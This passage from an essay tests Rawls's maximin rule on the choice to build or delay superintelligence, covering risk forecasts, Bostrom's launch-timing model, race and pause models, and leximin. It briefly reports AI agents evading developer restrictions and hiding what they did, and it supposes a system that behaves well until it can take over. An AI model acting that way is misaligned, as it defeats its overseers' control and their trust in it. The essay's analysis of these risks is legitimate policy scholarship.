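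In the 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor advised that if governments trusted any of the tournament's figures, they should trust the superforecasters', because experts in a subject usually forecast it less well than trained forecasters do. But on AI capabilities, the superforecasters have done worse than the experts. If the superforecasters' 0.38% figure for extinction by 2100 assumed that AI would improve slowly, it was probably too low.

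But these results do not test forecasts of catastrophe directly. Forecasts about test scores and competitions are numerous and can be checked within a few years, which makes it possible to identify good forecasters. Human extinction can happen at most once, and nobody would be left to check the forecasts. The two kinds of forecast also address different questions, since a person can underestimate how soon someone will build superintelligence and still be right that people will be able to control it. Faster progress mostly means that people will face the choice about superintelligence sooner, and it doesn't show how dangerous superintelligence is. It could raise *p* by leaving less time for safety research, but nobody has a scored record of forecasting that effect.

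### Pure and bounded uncertainty

Sunstein contrasts bounded uncertainty, in which people know only a probability's range, with pure Knightian uncertainty, in which they do not know even that. The two differ in degree, since a range from 1.99% to 2% is practically a known risk, while a range from 1% to 99% is practically pure uncertainty.

He thinks the pure kind is rare in regulation. Regulators often have data on how often something happens, and if they don't, they can usually defend a range, such as a 2% to 30% chance that a pandemic becomes catastrophic. They may also be able to assign probabilities to different probabilities. But he insists that exotic cases occur, and AI may be one. He asks whether the chance that AI will produce horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. People who derive probabilities only from observed frequencies cannot answer, and he doubts that people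 who treat probabilities as degrees of belief have any basis for an answer either.

Under bounded uncertainty, a regulator does not need a precise figure if the whole range is on one side of the break-even probability. The published estimates, which run from 0.38% to 50%, do not provide such a range, because they only show what people believe and do not establish that the probability lies between those figures.

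Lohn illustrates the difference with a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star must be at least one in six, which he calls Belief, and at most four in six, which he calls Plausibility. The gap between them comes from ignorance about the hidden sides. An estimate of 25% for AI catastrophe could mean that a quarter of the evidence points towards it and three quarters points away, or that there is almost no evidence and the little there is divides one to three. Lohn thinks that AI risk is mainly of the second kind, and that policymakers should therefore ask experts separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

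A lower bound on AI risk depends on how much weight one gives to views like Irving's. A skeptic who gives his view even a 1% chance of being right cannot consistently put the overall risk below 0.5%. To get below one in a million, the skeptic would have to be more than 99.9998% sure that Irving is wrong, and no theory justifies that much confidence. Narayanan and Kapoor object that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody should take it seriously without evidence. That's true, but Irving's estimate comes with arguments that many experts find plausible, and AI agents have already got around restrictions set by their developers, so it seems reasonable to give his view some weight. How much is again a matter of judgement, so the lower bound is soft, as is any upper bound.

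### Why equal chances do not help

The principle of insufficient reason is an old proposal that would turn even pure uncertainty into precise probabilities. Under this principle, people who have no reason to think one possibility more likely than another should treat them all as equally likely. The table for superintelligence has two columns, so the chance of catastrophe would be 50%. If today's world is worth 60, that is above the break-even probability of 40%, so holding back has the higher expected value.

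Sunstein calls the principle essentially arbitrary, because having no reason to think one possibility more likely than another is not a reason to think them equally likely. The result also depends on how people describe the possibilities, so it can change without any new evidence about AI. If someone divides the controllable column into three, according to whether a company, a government or the public ends up in control of superintelligence, there are four columns, the chance of catastrophe falls to 25%, and proceeding becomes the better choice. If someone else leaves that column whole but divides the uncontrollable one into extinction and a permanent loss of control that people survive, the chance of catastrophe rises to two thirds.

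Lohn's die raises the same problem on a smaller scale. He gets a one-in-three chance of a star by assuming that the hidden sides are like the visible ones. Someone who assumes that each hidden side is equally likely to be a star or a blank gets a five-in-twelve chance. Both assumptions sound neutral, and nothing about the die favours either.

Irving gives reasons for his 50% based on what AI systems could do, what they would be motivated to do and how people would respond, so the figure is not simply an application of this principle. But he also says it reflects unresolved debates. To the extent that it does, it measures how little people know, and a government should not treat it like the odds of a coin toss.

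### How far the condition holds

The first condition is fully met if the only defensible claim about the probability of AI catastrophe is that it is neither zero nor one. It is unmet if good evidence places the probability clearly above or below the break-even point. It is partly met if the evidence makes some probabilities unreasonable but the remaining range includes the break-even point.

The evidence favours the last of these, and the condition is closer to fully met than to unmet. Nobody has the knowledge needed to support a figure of one in a billion, or Yampolskiy's 99.99%. But informed people defend figures from a fraction of 1% to more than half, and no reference class, theory or record shows which of them are right. That range includes the break-even probabilities of both a chooser who values today's world at 99, which is 1%, and a chooser who values it at 60, which is 40%.

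The answer is different for people with more extreme values. Someone who puts today's world at 99.99 has a break-even probability of one in 10,000, which is below nearly all the serious estimates. The numbers are then good enough, unreliable as they are, and expected utility already favours holding back. Someone who puts today's world at 10 would proceed unless the chance of catastrophe was above 90%, and very few estimates are that high. (How probable a threat must be before it counts as realistic belongs with the third condition, and rules that use a whole range of probabilities are alternatives to maximin.)

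The condition could also stop holding. Kapoor and Narayanan believe that AI progress is continuous, and that recent incidents support this, because people noticed rogue agents that were still far from able to do serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. If that pattern continues, researchers may be able to learn from a series of small failures, as astronomers do from small asteroids, and eventually produce a reliable estimate. Irving, however, expects the most important questions to remain open until it is too late. If a system behaved well only until it was powerful enough to take over, researchers would have no series of small failures to learn from.

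A defender of maximin does not have to show that the probability estimates are worthless, because Rawls came to accept that the first condition need only hold in part if the other two are strong enough.

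## Testing the second condition: how much is lost by holding back?

Rawls's second condition, that the chooser cares very little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, is the one of his three that AI most plausibly fails. Here the minimum is today's world, and the gains above it might include cures for most diseases.

Sunstein turns the condition into a dilemma. If people could remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe for $1, of course they should pay, but this is the trivial case that Steel complained of. If removing the danger means giving up a great deal, people do care about what they would lose, and Rawls's condition is not met. The rule therefore seems justified only where it is trivial. Sunstein thinks AI is a case where people would give up a great deal, because eliminating its worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

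But Sunstein doesn't treat the dilemma as decisive. Many cases fall between a $1 sacrifice and a ruinous one, and for these he would ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people lose by avoiding it. Both questions have rough answers even when nobody knows the probabilities. In his example, a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or a net loss of $10 million. A follower of maximin would ban it, which looks silly if a society can easily absorb the loss. The ban would look much better if the possible loss were human extinction. Sunstein thinks strong protective measures can be reasonable against a catastrophe of unknown probability, including one from AI, though much depends on how large the sacrifice is.

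### What people alive today stand to gain

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to measure how much people who already exist would lose by holding back. He takes a person-affecting standpoint, which gives no weight to people who might be born later. He also leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens, digital minds with moral status and the possibility that we live in a simulation.

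Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that accumulates. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds, it brings many years of better health. Bostrom rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play roulette is safe, but humanity isn't safe if it declines to build superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die too if nothing changes. He thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing, for instance by regrowing neurons lost to Alzheimer's.

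His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. With it, he assumes that everyone's risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Someone who faced that risk for ever would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

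(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. On the earlier scale from 0 to 100, it puts today's world at about 3.

The figure depends heavily on how much longer people would live. Bostrom also considers a smaller gain of 20 years, in case ageing proves hard to treat. That lowers the threshold to 33% and raises the value of today's world to 67 out of 100. If life after the launch were also twice as good as life now, the threshold would rise to 67%. Even 33% is a much larger risk than most people would say they'd accept.

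### How long to wait

Now or never is a false choice, as it is for a patient who could wait for a better surgeon. In Bostrom's next model, safety research reduces the probability of catastrophe by a fixed fraction each year, while people continue to die at the present rate. If the launch happens after *t* years, the expected number of remaining years of life is:

E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

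The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch, the chance that the launch goes well, and the 1,400 years that follow. Here *m*₀ is the death rate today (1/40 a year), *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), *p*₀ is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened now, and *r* is the rate at which that risk declines. The best launch time is:

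*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than a person's risk of dying during that year. At today's death rate, the risk of dying is about 2.5% a year, so waiting a year is well worth it if this lowers the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 45%, but not if it lowers it from 5% to 4.5%.

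Working through the formula for a range of cases gives these delays:

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

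(The percentages are proportional, so a 50% risk that falls 10% a year is 45% after one year and 40.5% after two.)

Long delays make sense only if the risk starts high and falls at a moderate pace. If safety research is very fast, the work is soon done, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little. If the risk falls 10% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 19%, however high it started. If it falls only 1% a year, the best time is when it reaches 69%.

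Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in several ways, which partly cancel out. When the risk starts at 50% and falls 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. But many people care less about the distant future than about the next few decades. If each year counts 3% less than the one before it, the best delay grows to 11.3 years, because the centuries after a successful launch lose most of their value. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, the delay shrinks to 6.7 years, because impatient people want the better life sooner. Even if that life were infinitely good, the best delay would be 3.6 years, because it would still be worth waiting for better odds of reaching it.

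The last of these changes reflects that people may value extra years less the more they already have. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately. Bostrom represents this with a concave utility function, whose curvature comes from studies of how people value length of life. In the same example, adding it raises the best delay from 6.7 years to a little over 8. The risk at launch is then about 21%, so on these assumptions ordinary risk aversion leads to far less caution than maximin.

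The timing of a pause also matters. Until a system capable of superintelligence exists, researchers have to work on weaker ones. Once they have it, they can probe it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research, so Bostrom expects safety to improve very rapidly for some weeks or months, fairly rapidly for about another year, and then more and more slowly. For many settings of his model, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If developers can also test the system during the pause, the best plan is to launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than fix a launch date in advance. This is true even though the tests he models are good enough to distinguish a terrible system from a tolerable one but hardly good enough to distinguish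 a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

### Assumptions that carry the conclusion

Critics of the paper object that its assumptions largely settle the answer in advance. If only the lives of people who exist now matter, and superintelligence is their only route to living for centuries, it is hardly surprising that they should risk almost everything to get it. The equations then determine how long to delay.

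One objection is that the model counts only quality-adjusted years of life, which leaves out other things most people want. They want their children to live happily and the world to go on after they die, and some want to live in a world they can still understand. A patient considering surgery can take all of this into account and refuse, but in the model a planner decides for all eight billion people at once.

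A rough calculation shows how much difference such wishes could make. Suppose each person values humanity's survival as highly as another 1,400 years of their own life. In the simple choice between now and never, this adds 1,400 years to the value of every outcome except extinction, and the threshold falls from 97% to about 49%. For the threshold to fall to 10%, each person would have to value humanity's survival at about 12,200 years of their own life. That figure is so high mostly because the calculation assumes that a person's thousandth extra year is worth as much as the first. Someone who cares about the next few decades, and about their grandchildren, could reach a threshold of 10% without placing such an extreme value on humanity's survival.

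The model also leaves out outcomes worse than death. If the people who control superintelligence used it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, a longer life would make matters worse. Bostrom also gives little attention to other ways of living longer. He examines what happens if the death rate falls without superintelligence, and accepts that effective treatments for ageing could justify much longer delays. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, they might sensibly wait 50 years, because their risk of dying in that time would be about what people now face in less than ten. But he treats this case as a variation and doesn't estimate its probability, which greatly affects how much people lose by holding back.

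Bostrom acknowledges most of these limits. He adopts the person-affecting standpoint as one of several, and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. He thinks concern for one's family may roughly cancel out, since the young also have parents and grandparents who would not live through a long delay. He points out that nobody can set the date of superintelligence, that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, and that his analysis on its own supports no particular policy.

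The model therefore bears on the second condition, though it doesn't establish that anyone should launch superintelligence at a 19% risk of extinction. People who expect superintelligence to end ageing, and who would welcome that, cannot honestly say they care very little about gains above today's world. A defender of maximin has to reject the expectation, deny that people would welcome an end to ageing, or show that holding back wouldn't mean giving it up.

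### A delay or a permanent halt

The last of these replies is the most promising, because holding back until some condition is met may only postpone the benefits. The same model shows how different the two sacrifices are. In the table below, 0 is extinction and 100 is a safe launch today. Every launch is assumed to be safe. The middle column weights all years equally. The right-hand column gives each year 3% less weight than the one before and treats life after the launch as twice as good as life before it.

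| Length of delay | All years equal | Later years count less, life improves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 98 | 96 |
| 5 years | 89 | 83 |
| 10 years | 79 | 70 |
| 20 years | 62 | 52 |
| For ever | 3 | 28 |

The average person loses only a few points by waiting a year. If launching now carried a 10% risk of extinction and waiting removed that risk entirely, a four-year delay would be worth it in the middle column, but a five-year delay would not quite be. With a permanent halt, the average person loses most of the scale in either column.

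The length of the delay therefore matters. Lifland and his colleagues think getting the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. They do not think people are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, or give it the right goals. If the slowdown took 20 years, then by the figures in the middle column, the wait would be justified only if launching now carried a risk above 38%. Lifland's group may well accept that, but they would be relying on a high estimate of the danger, and maximin was supposed to work without one.

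Maximin also can't recommend the kind of delay that gives up little. Suppose people decide to wait ten years and then launch regardless. If the system might still be uncontrollable, the worst outcome of waiting is extinction, the same as the worst outcome of launching now, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either. To secure a better minimum, people have to hold back until extinction is no longer a credible result of launching. They might never reach that point, and would then give up nearly everything they could have gained from superintelligence. The minimum they can be sure of is therefore today's world without superintelligence, for ever.

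Rawls's reason for the condition suggests a way out. He thought that a chooser who cares little for further gains has no good reason to take a chance for them. If a halt would probably end within a few years, then taking the chance now would mostly gain an earlier start, and a person may not think that worth risking extinction. This argument is sensible, but it brings one probability back into the decision, because it depends on a judgement that the halt would probably end.

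People disagree about that judgement too. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the researcher Katja Grace (2026) says there is little risk that a halt to AI development would last for an extremely long time. She compares people who worry about this to a man on fire who refuses to be put out in case he can never get warm again. She argues that people will not forget about superintelligence if it is so valuable, and she sees no reason to think the present generation is so much more able to act than later ones. She also thinks that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much regulation.

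Three weeks later, a writer called wolajacy took the opposite view on the same forum, LessWrong. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI advances because computing gets steadily cheaper, a trend known as Moore's law, and because investors keep putting in more money. Since investment depends on momentum and investors scare easily, a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long period in which funding dries up, and the process would be hard to restart. For wolajacy, never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk.

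Wolajacy's premises support a slow restart better than they support no restart. If investment collapsed, computing would continue to get cheaper, making another attempt easier to pay for each decade. An AI winter might greatly harm people alive today, especially older people, but humanity could still get the technology later. Grace's argument is stronger on this point, but people may want the technology and still not get it. Bostrom describes how a halt could persist without anyone choosing to make it permanent, just as a person who resolves to go swimming may put it off every time they reach the cold water. Even without this inconsistency, the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and by then other healthy people will be in charge. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but worries more about a single dominant actor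 or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

A permanent halt is therefore a real possibility, though probably not the most likely result of a pause. Anyone designing a pause also faces a tradeoff, because an agreement strong enough to stop every developer is the kind most likely to last too long.

### Whose gains count

The average loss from delay doesn't show how widely people differ. Bostrom's model assumes a constant death rate, so a person expected to live another 40 years has a 95% chance of surviving a two-year delay, while a person expected to live another two years has a 37% chance. People who are old, ill, poor or miserable generally have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain. Bostrom adds that if policy gives extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice do, the best launch date is earlier. This is awkward for anyone who bases maximin on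 Rawls, because his difference principle also favours the worst off, and a trustee for a dying patient may not regard the patient's present condition as satisfactory.

Some people might care little about the gains. Bostrom describes a "full cup" view, on which it is bad to die before about 70 but living much longer than that is not significantly better. For someone who holds this view and is in reasonable health, most of the 1,400 years are worth very little, and Rawls's condition comes close to holding. Others would find a world without ageing repellent, for religious or other reasons. Bostrom thinks the full cup view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This shows that old people in poor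 health value their remaining time, which is some evidence against the full cup view, although people who want another year may not want another thousand.

Counting future people makes a delay much easier to justify. If civilization could flourish for a million years, a ten-year delay loses a hundred-thousandth of that time, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 0.001 percentage points. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on this view, very long delays can be best if they reduce existential risk. The 170,000 deaths a day that dominate his new paper barely affect this calculation. But a permanent halt becomes much worse, because every later generation would also go without the benefits.

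Longtermists, who think that the most important effects of today's decisions are on the far future, often argue for delay in this way and regard the argument as plain utilitarianism. One objection is that the argument depends on an unstated preference for the human species. An asteroid that killed everyone would probably leave nothing of value behind, whereas an AI takeover might leave a thriving civilization of AIs. A utilitarian counts well-being wherever it occurs, so if those AIs had lives worth living, human extinction would not waste the whole future. The remaining loss would be the harm to people alive at the time, who also have the most to lose from delay.

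Utilitarians can repair the argument by adding that AIs might not be conscious, or that they might fill the universe with suffering or with things of no value. The objector accepts that this is possible but says that supporters have offered little evidence for it, and that an AI civilization could just as well turn out better than a human one. But even a small difference in expected value would be enough to justify delay. If an AI civilization would be worth, on average, only 1% less than a human one, and a ten-year delay would cut the risk of takeover by ten percentage points, the delay would save 0.1% of the future's value, a hundred times what it loses by using up time. Only someone who thinks the two civilizations are almost exactly equal in expected value, or that the AI one is better, can reject this conclusion.

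Other defenders of delay accept that they value humanity for its own sake. Rawls's condition allows this, because it depends on what the chooser cares about, and a chooser need not be a utilitarian. The objection matters more when a government has to justify years of delay to a citizen who will die waiting and who doesn't agree that the survival of the species is worth more than her life.

Survival may also be too low a standard. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) criticizes a rule Bostrom named Maxipok, under which people who want to do good impartially should maximize the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe. The rule would make sense if nearly every future were either almost worthless or almost as good as possible, but the paper argues that surviving futures could differ enormously, depending for example on who holds power when lasting institutions are set up. In one of its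 cases, governments can form a strong world government that lowers the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0 but makes the future permanently 5% worse by entrenching authoritarian control. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, the expected value is 0.99 × 100 = 99 without the world government and 95 with it. Maxipok favours forming it, and so would maximin, since extinction remains possible otherwise.

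People who reason this way clearly care about what they could gain above the minimum, so they don't meet Rawls's condition. They may still have reason to delay advanced AI. *Beyond Existential Risk* includes postponing it among the ways to improve the long-term future, because a delay might give people more time to deliberate before making irreversible decisions. Someone who reasons this way could therefore support a delay but oppose a permanent halt, or oppose a delay if it required a world government of the kind just described.

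### For whom the condition holds

The condition fails for most choosers if a halt might never end. It fails for anyone who wants much longer and healthier lives, whether for themselves or for future generations. It holds for people who are content with a normal lifespan in something like today's world and expect the same for their descendants. On Aldred's reading, it also holds for anyone who thinks no gain could outweigh extinction, however long the delay.

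A delay that will very probably end is easier to defend. A healthy person who cares mainly about their own life could regard the loss from waiting a year or two, or perhaps even five, as minor. If the delay lasts ten or twenty years, they would lose too much to care very little about it. Someone who gives full weight to future people can regard the loss from a delay of several decades as almost equally minor. For a person who is likely to die within a few years of something superintelligence might cure, even a short delay fails the second condition.

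A society includes all of these people, so no single answer is true for everyone. Most could probably accept that a few more years of life as it is now would meet Rawls's later standard of a reasonably satisfactory minimum. A longer wait would need a better reason than indifference to the gains. Someone who finds the minimum unsatisfactory also can't use Rawls's relaxed version of the first condition to justify ignoring the probabilities.

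## Testing the third condition: which options have unacceptable outcomes?

Rawls's third condition requires that the rejected options have outcomes people can hardly accept. Proceeding with AI development plainly has such an outcome, because it could end in extinction. But if holding back could end just as badly, its worst outcome is also unacceptable, and maximin gives no reason to choose it over proceeding.

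Rawls never wrote about the risk of extinction, but Porter and Gibbons argue in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* that the people in his original position would care greatly about reducing it. These people don't know which generation they belong to, so they must choose principles they would want every earlier generation to have followed. No generation would want its predecessors to have been careless with its survival. Rawls also put meeting people's basic needs before even the basic liberties, since people need some food and safety to make use of their rights. Extinction would leave nobody to use them. Unlike the longtermist case for delay, this argument doesn't involve adding up the well-being of future people.

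Porter and Gibbons call a catastrophe existential if it permanently destroys humanity's ability to develop a sense of justice and to pursue a conception of a good life. Extinction would do that, and so would a worldwide system of oppression from which people could never recover. Their argument supports the claim that an AI catastrophe would be unacceptable, but not the claim that one is likely. They mention AI with the wrong goals as a controversial risk, and people behind the veil of ignorance can rely only on well-established facts.

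A person who cares only about their own life might not think Rawls's condition is met here. Unless someone cures ageing without advanced AI, that person will eventually die even if people hold back from building it, so the worst outcome of both options is death, and only the timing differs. The condition applies only if the chooser cares whether humanity survives, but such a chooser also has to care about any catastrophe that holding back might cause or fail to prevent.

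### Precautions that carry their own dangers

Some versions of the precautionary principle require action against any catastrophe that is merely possible. Neil Manson called this the catastrophe principle and compared it to Pascal's wager, which recommends believing in God because the punishment for unbelief might be eternal. As Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, a familiar objection to the wager is that God might instead punish people who believe out of caution and reward those who follow the evidence. Manson similarly objects that the precaution might itself lead to catastrophe, so the catastrophe principle also gives people a reason not to take it.

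Sunstein (2002) argues in *The Paralyzing Principle* that strong precaution forbids even doing nothing, and uses arsenic in American drinking water as an example. A stricter limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives annually, although in the worst case keeping the old limit could kill more than 100 people a year. But regulatory costs make people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. Some estimates suggest that regulation causes one death for every $7 million it costs. On that disputed figure, the stricter limit could kill about 30 people a year. Someone who must avoid every risk of death therefore can't tighten the limit or keep the old one.

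Sunstein thinks people often miss such dangers because they mind losses more than forgone gains and wrongly regard nature as benign. The table for superintelligence may reflect the same habit, since it shows today's world simply continuing if people hold back.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two replies to Sunstein. Most formulations of the precautionary principle require a severe danger, so they don't apply to every small risk, and the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. Rawls's third condition fits the first reply well. Thirty deaths from an expensive water regulation would be terrible but not comparable to human extinction, so a principle limited to extinction would not apply to them. That limit excludes most of Sunstein's examples but doesn't resolve Manson's objection, because holding back might itself end in extinction.

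### If someone else builds it first

The most obvious danger for a developer that holds back is that a less careful rival will build superintelligence. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race between two players, such as the United States and China, to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. Tan assumes that the first to deploy it takes nearly all the benefits and that both players suffer equally if it is unsafe. In the model, more time on safety research makes AGI more likely to be safe, though each extra month helps less than the one before.

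Let *V* be the value of safe AGI, *π* the probability that it is safe, *D* the damage to each player if it isn't, *I* the cost of deploying it, and *S* the loser's share of the benefits. The expected payoffs are then:

- Deploying first = (1 − *S*) × *πV* − (1 − *π*) × *D* − *I*
- Coming second = *S* × *πV* − (1 − *π*) × *D*

The damage term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. As long as the loser gets less than half the benefits, deploying first is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however large *D* is.

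For example, suppose AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, costs 10 to deploy and would do 1,000 of damage to each player if it was unsafe, and only the first player to deploy it gains its value. Deploying first is better than coming second once AGI is worth more than 12.5, but its expected payoff is negative until AGI is worth 262.5. If AGI is worth 100, the expected payoff is −130 for deploying first and −200 for coming second, so each player rushes to deploy even though it expects a net loss. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 262.5 the "suicide region". If the damage rises to 10,000, the upper end of the region rises to 2,512.5 but the lower end stays at 12.5, so greater damage widens the region without deterring either player.

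A player has more reason to deploy first if it believes it is the more careful developer, and both players can believe this about themselves. If a player thinks its own AGI would be 80% safe and its rival's only 70%, deploying first gains it an extra 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 in avoided damage. That is more than the deployment cost of 10, so the player would deploy first even if AGI had no other value.

Tan's result depends on assuming that the rival will deploy AGI. In the example, if neither player deployed it, both would get 0, which is better than −130 or −200. Tan accepts that cooperation can be stable if players choose whether to race before the race begins, but argues that a race already under way is different.

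In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) do let each of two states choose between pausing and racing. They give racing a 15% risk of catastrophe and allow the harm from catastrophe to exceed the value of winning. If the states judge that harm small enough and are almost level, both race. If they judge it large enough, pausing is in the interest of both. In some cases in between, each state prefers a joint pause to a joint race but will pause only if it can trust the other to do the same. The two models differ on whether fear of catastrophe can stop a race, but in both, a player that holds back alone may still suffer the catastrophe.

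In Tan's model, the damage cancels out only if it is equally likely whoever goes first, but under maximin it cancels out whatever the probabilities are. A company sure that its own system had a 1% chance of causing extinction and its rival's had a 90% chance would face the same worst outcome whether or not it went first.

### Conflict, concentrated power and other disasters

A worldwide halt would remove the problem of a rival if everyone complied, but countries might fight over enforcing it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think either might still risk nuclear war to stop the other gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the other's AI was clearly improving itself rapidly.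 A government that suspected a secret project during a halt might reason the same way. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), want states to deter any grab for dominance by threatening "disabling sabotage". Such sabotage could escalate if a state acted on a false suspicion.

But Rendall and colleagues think racing is itself a cause of war, because it would speed up automated warfare and make each side unsure how strong the other is. Both options therefore risk war, and a halt that both sides trusted might make war less likely.

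The danger of cheating may grow during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading developer and a follower. In its baseline, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of a pause, but less than six months after two years of compliance, because computing power keeps growing. Even so, the probability of catastrophe is 80% if the two race and 6.7% if both comply with a two-year pause. If AI takes twice as long to reach superhuman levels at full speed, the probabilities are 87% and 26.1%. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but some risk remains under the pause in both cases.

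A pause can also make things worse. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers a laboratory that pauses without learning anything about safety. While it waits, its existing systems still pose a risk. When it resumes, it has more computing power, so it spends less time at the dangerous levels that follow. In one example, the pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.72 percentage points, but a pause that starts after month 12.8 raises it. The AI Futures Project warns that computing power left unused during an international agreement could make progress extremely fast once the agreement ended.

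Some also fear that whoever enforces the halt will acquire too much power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a long moratorium may be the only way to allow enough time for safety research, and that an international project might then develop advanced AI slowly. It does not settle which controls would make such a project properly democratic. If the enforcing body became a permanent worldwide tyranny, Porter and Gibbons would count that as an existential catastrophe. But proceeding with AI development could also lead to such a tyranny, since a company or government in control of a superintelligence might be very hard to remove.

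Holding back might also leave people exposed to a disaster that superintelligence would have prevented, such as an engineered pandemic. Porter and Gibbons cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the total existential risk over the next century is about one in six. That estimate includes the risk from AI, so it doesn't measure the danger of a century without superintelligence. Ord puts some of the other risks far lower, such as one in a billion for a catastrophic stellar explosion. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, write that superintelligent AI is broadly agreed to be the main contributor to extinction risk. A halt also wouldn't have to cover every kind of AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* predicts that some systems would pose little danger and could continue to run. These might help design vaccines or detect new diseases.

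These dangers matter more if a halt never ends. If other threats carried only a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years would be about 37%. Today's world is therefore not quite a guaranteed minimum.

### When both options can end at zero

Take the engineered pandemic as an example, and suppose that it would cause extinction unless people had a controllable superintelligence to stop it. The table for superintelligence then needs four columns:

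| Option | Controllable, no pandemic | Controllable, pandemic | Uncontrollable, no pandemic | Uncontrollable, pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold back | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

The worst outcome of each option is now 0, so the two tie and maximin no longer favours holding back. They tie however likely the pandemic is, even if its probability is one in a billion.

The usual way to break such ties is leximin, short for lexical maximin. Someone following it compares the options' worst outcomes, then their second-worst if those are equal, and so on until they find a difference. In the table, each option has two zeros, so their worst and second-worst outcomes are equal. The third-worst is 100 for proceeding and 60 for holding back, so leximin favours proceeding.

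That verdict depends on how people describe the possibilities. If someone divides uncontrollable superintelligence into sudden and gradual takeovers, the table has six columns, with four zeros for proceeding and three for holding back. The fourth-worst outcome is then 0 for proceeding and 60 for holding back, so leximin favours holding back. If someone then divides pandemics into natural and engineered ones, the table has nine columns, with six zeros for each option, and leximin favours proceeding again. The verdict changes each time even though nobody has learned anything new about AI or pandemics. Treating unknown possibilities as equally likely has the same flaw.

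Even with an agreed list of columns, leximin ignores how likely each one is. It could treat the 80% and 6.7% risks in *Agreements Have a Clock* as equally bad, although almost anyone would choose the pause given those figures.

The tie also depends on treating all catastrophes as equally bad. Suppose people think permanent tyranny is worse than extinction and give it a value of −20. If only a halt could lead to tyranny, maximin favours proceeding, however unlikely the tyranny is. If proceeding could lead to it as well, the options tie again at −20.

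### Which threats are credible enough to count

A defender of maximin can reply that most of the threats from holding back are too far-fetched to include in the decision table. Gardiner already requires threats to be realistic, but it is hard to decide how realistic they must be. If the threshold is too low, Manson's objection still applies. Turner and Hartzell point out that a threshold set too high would exclude the uncertain threats the principle was meant to address.

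In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a failure would be, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms treat many patients who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because missing a real one would be much worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is the worse error. In each case, the conclusion that would do more harm if wrong has to meet a higher standard of proof.

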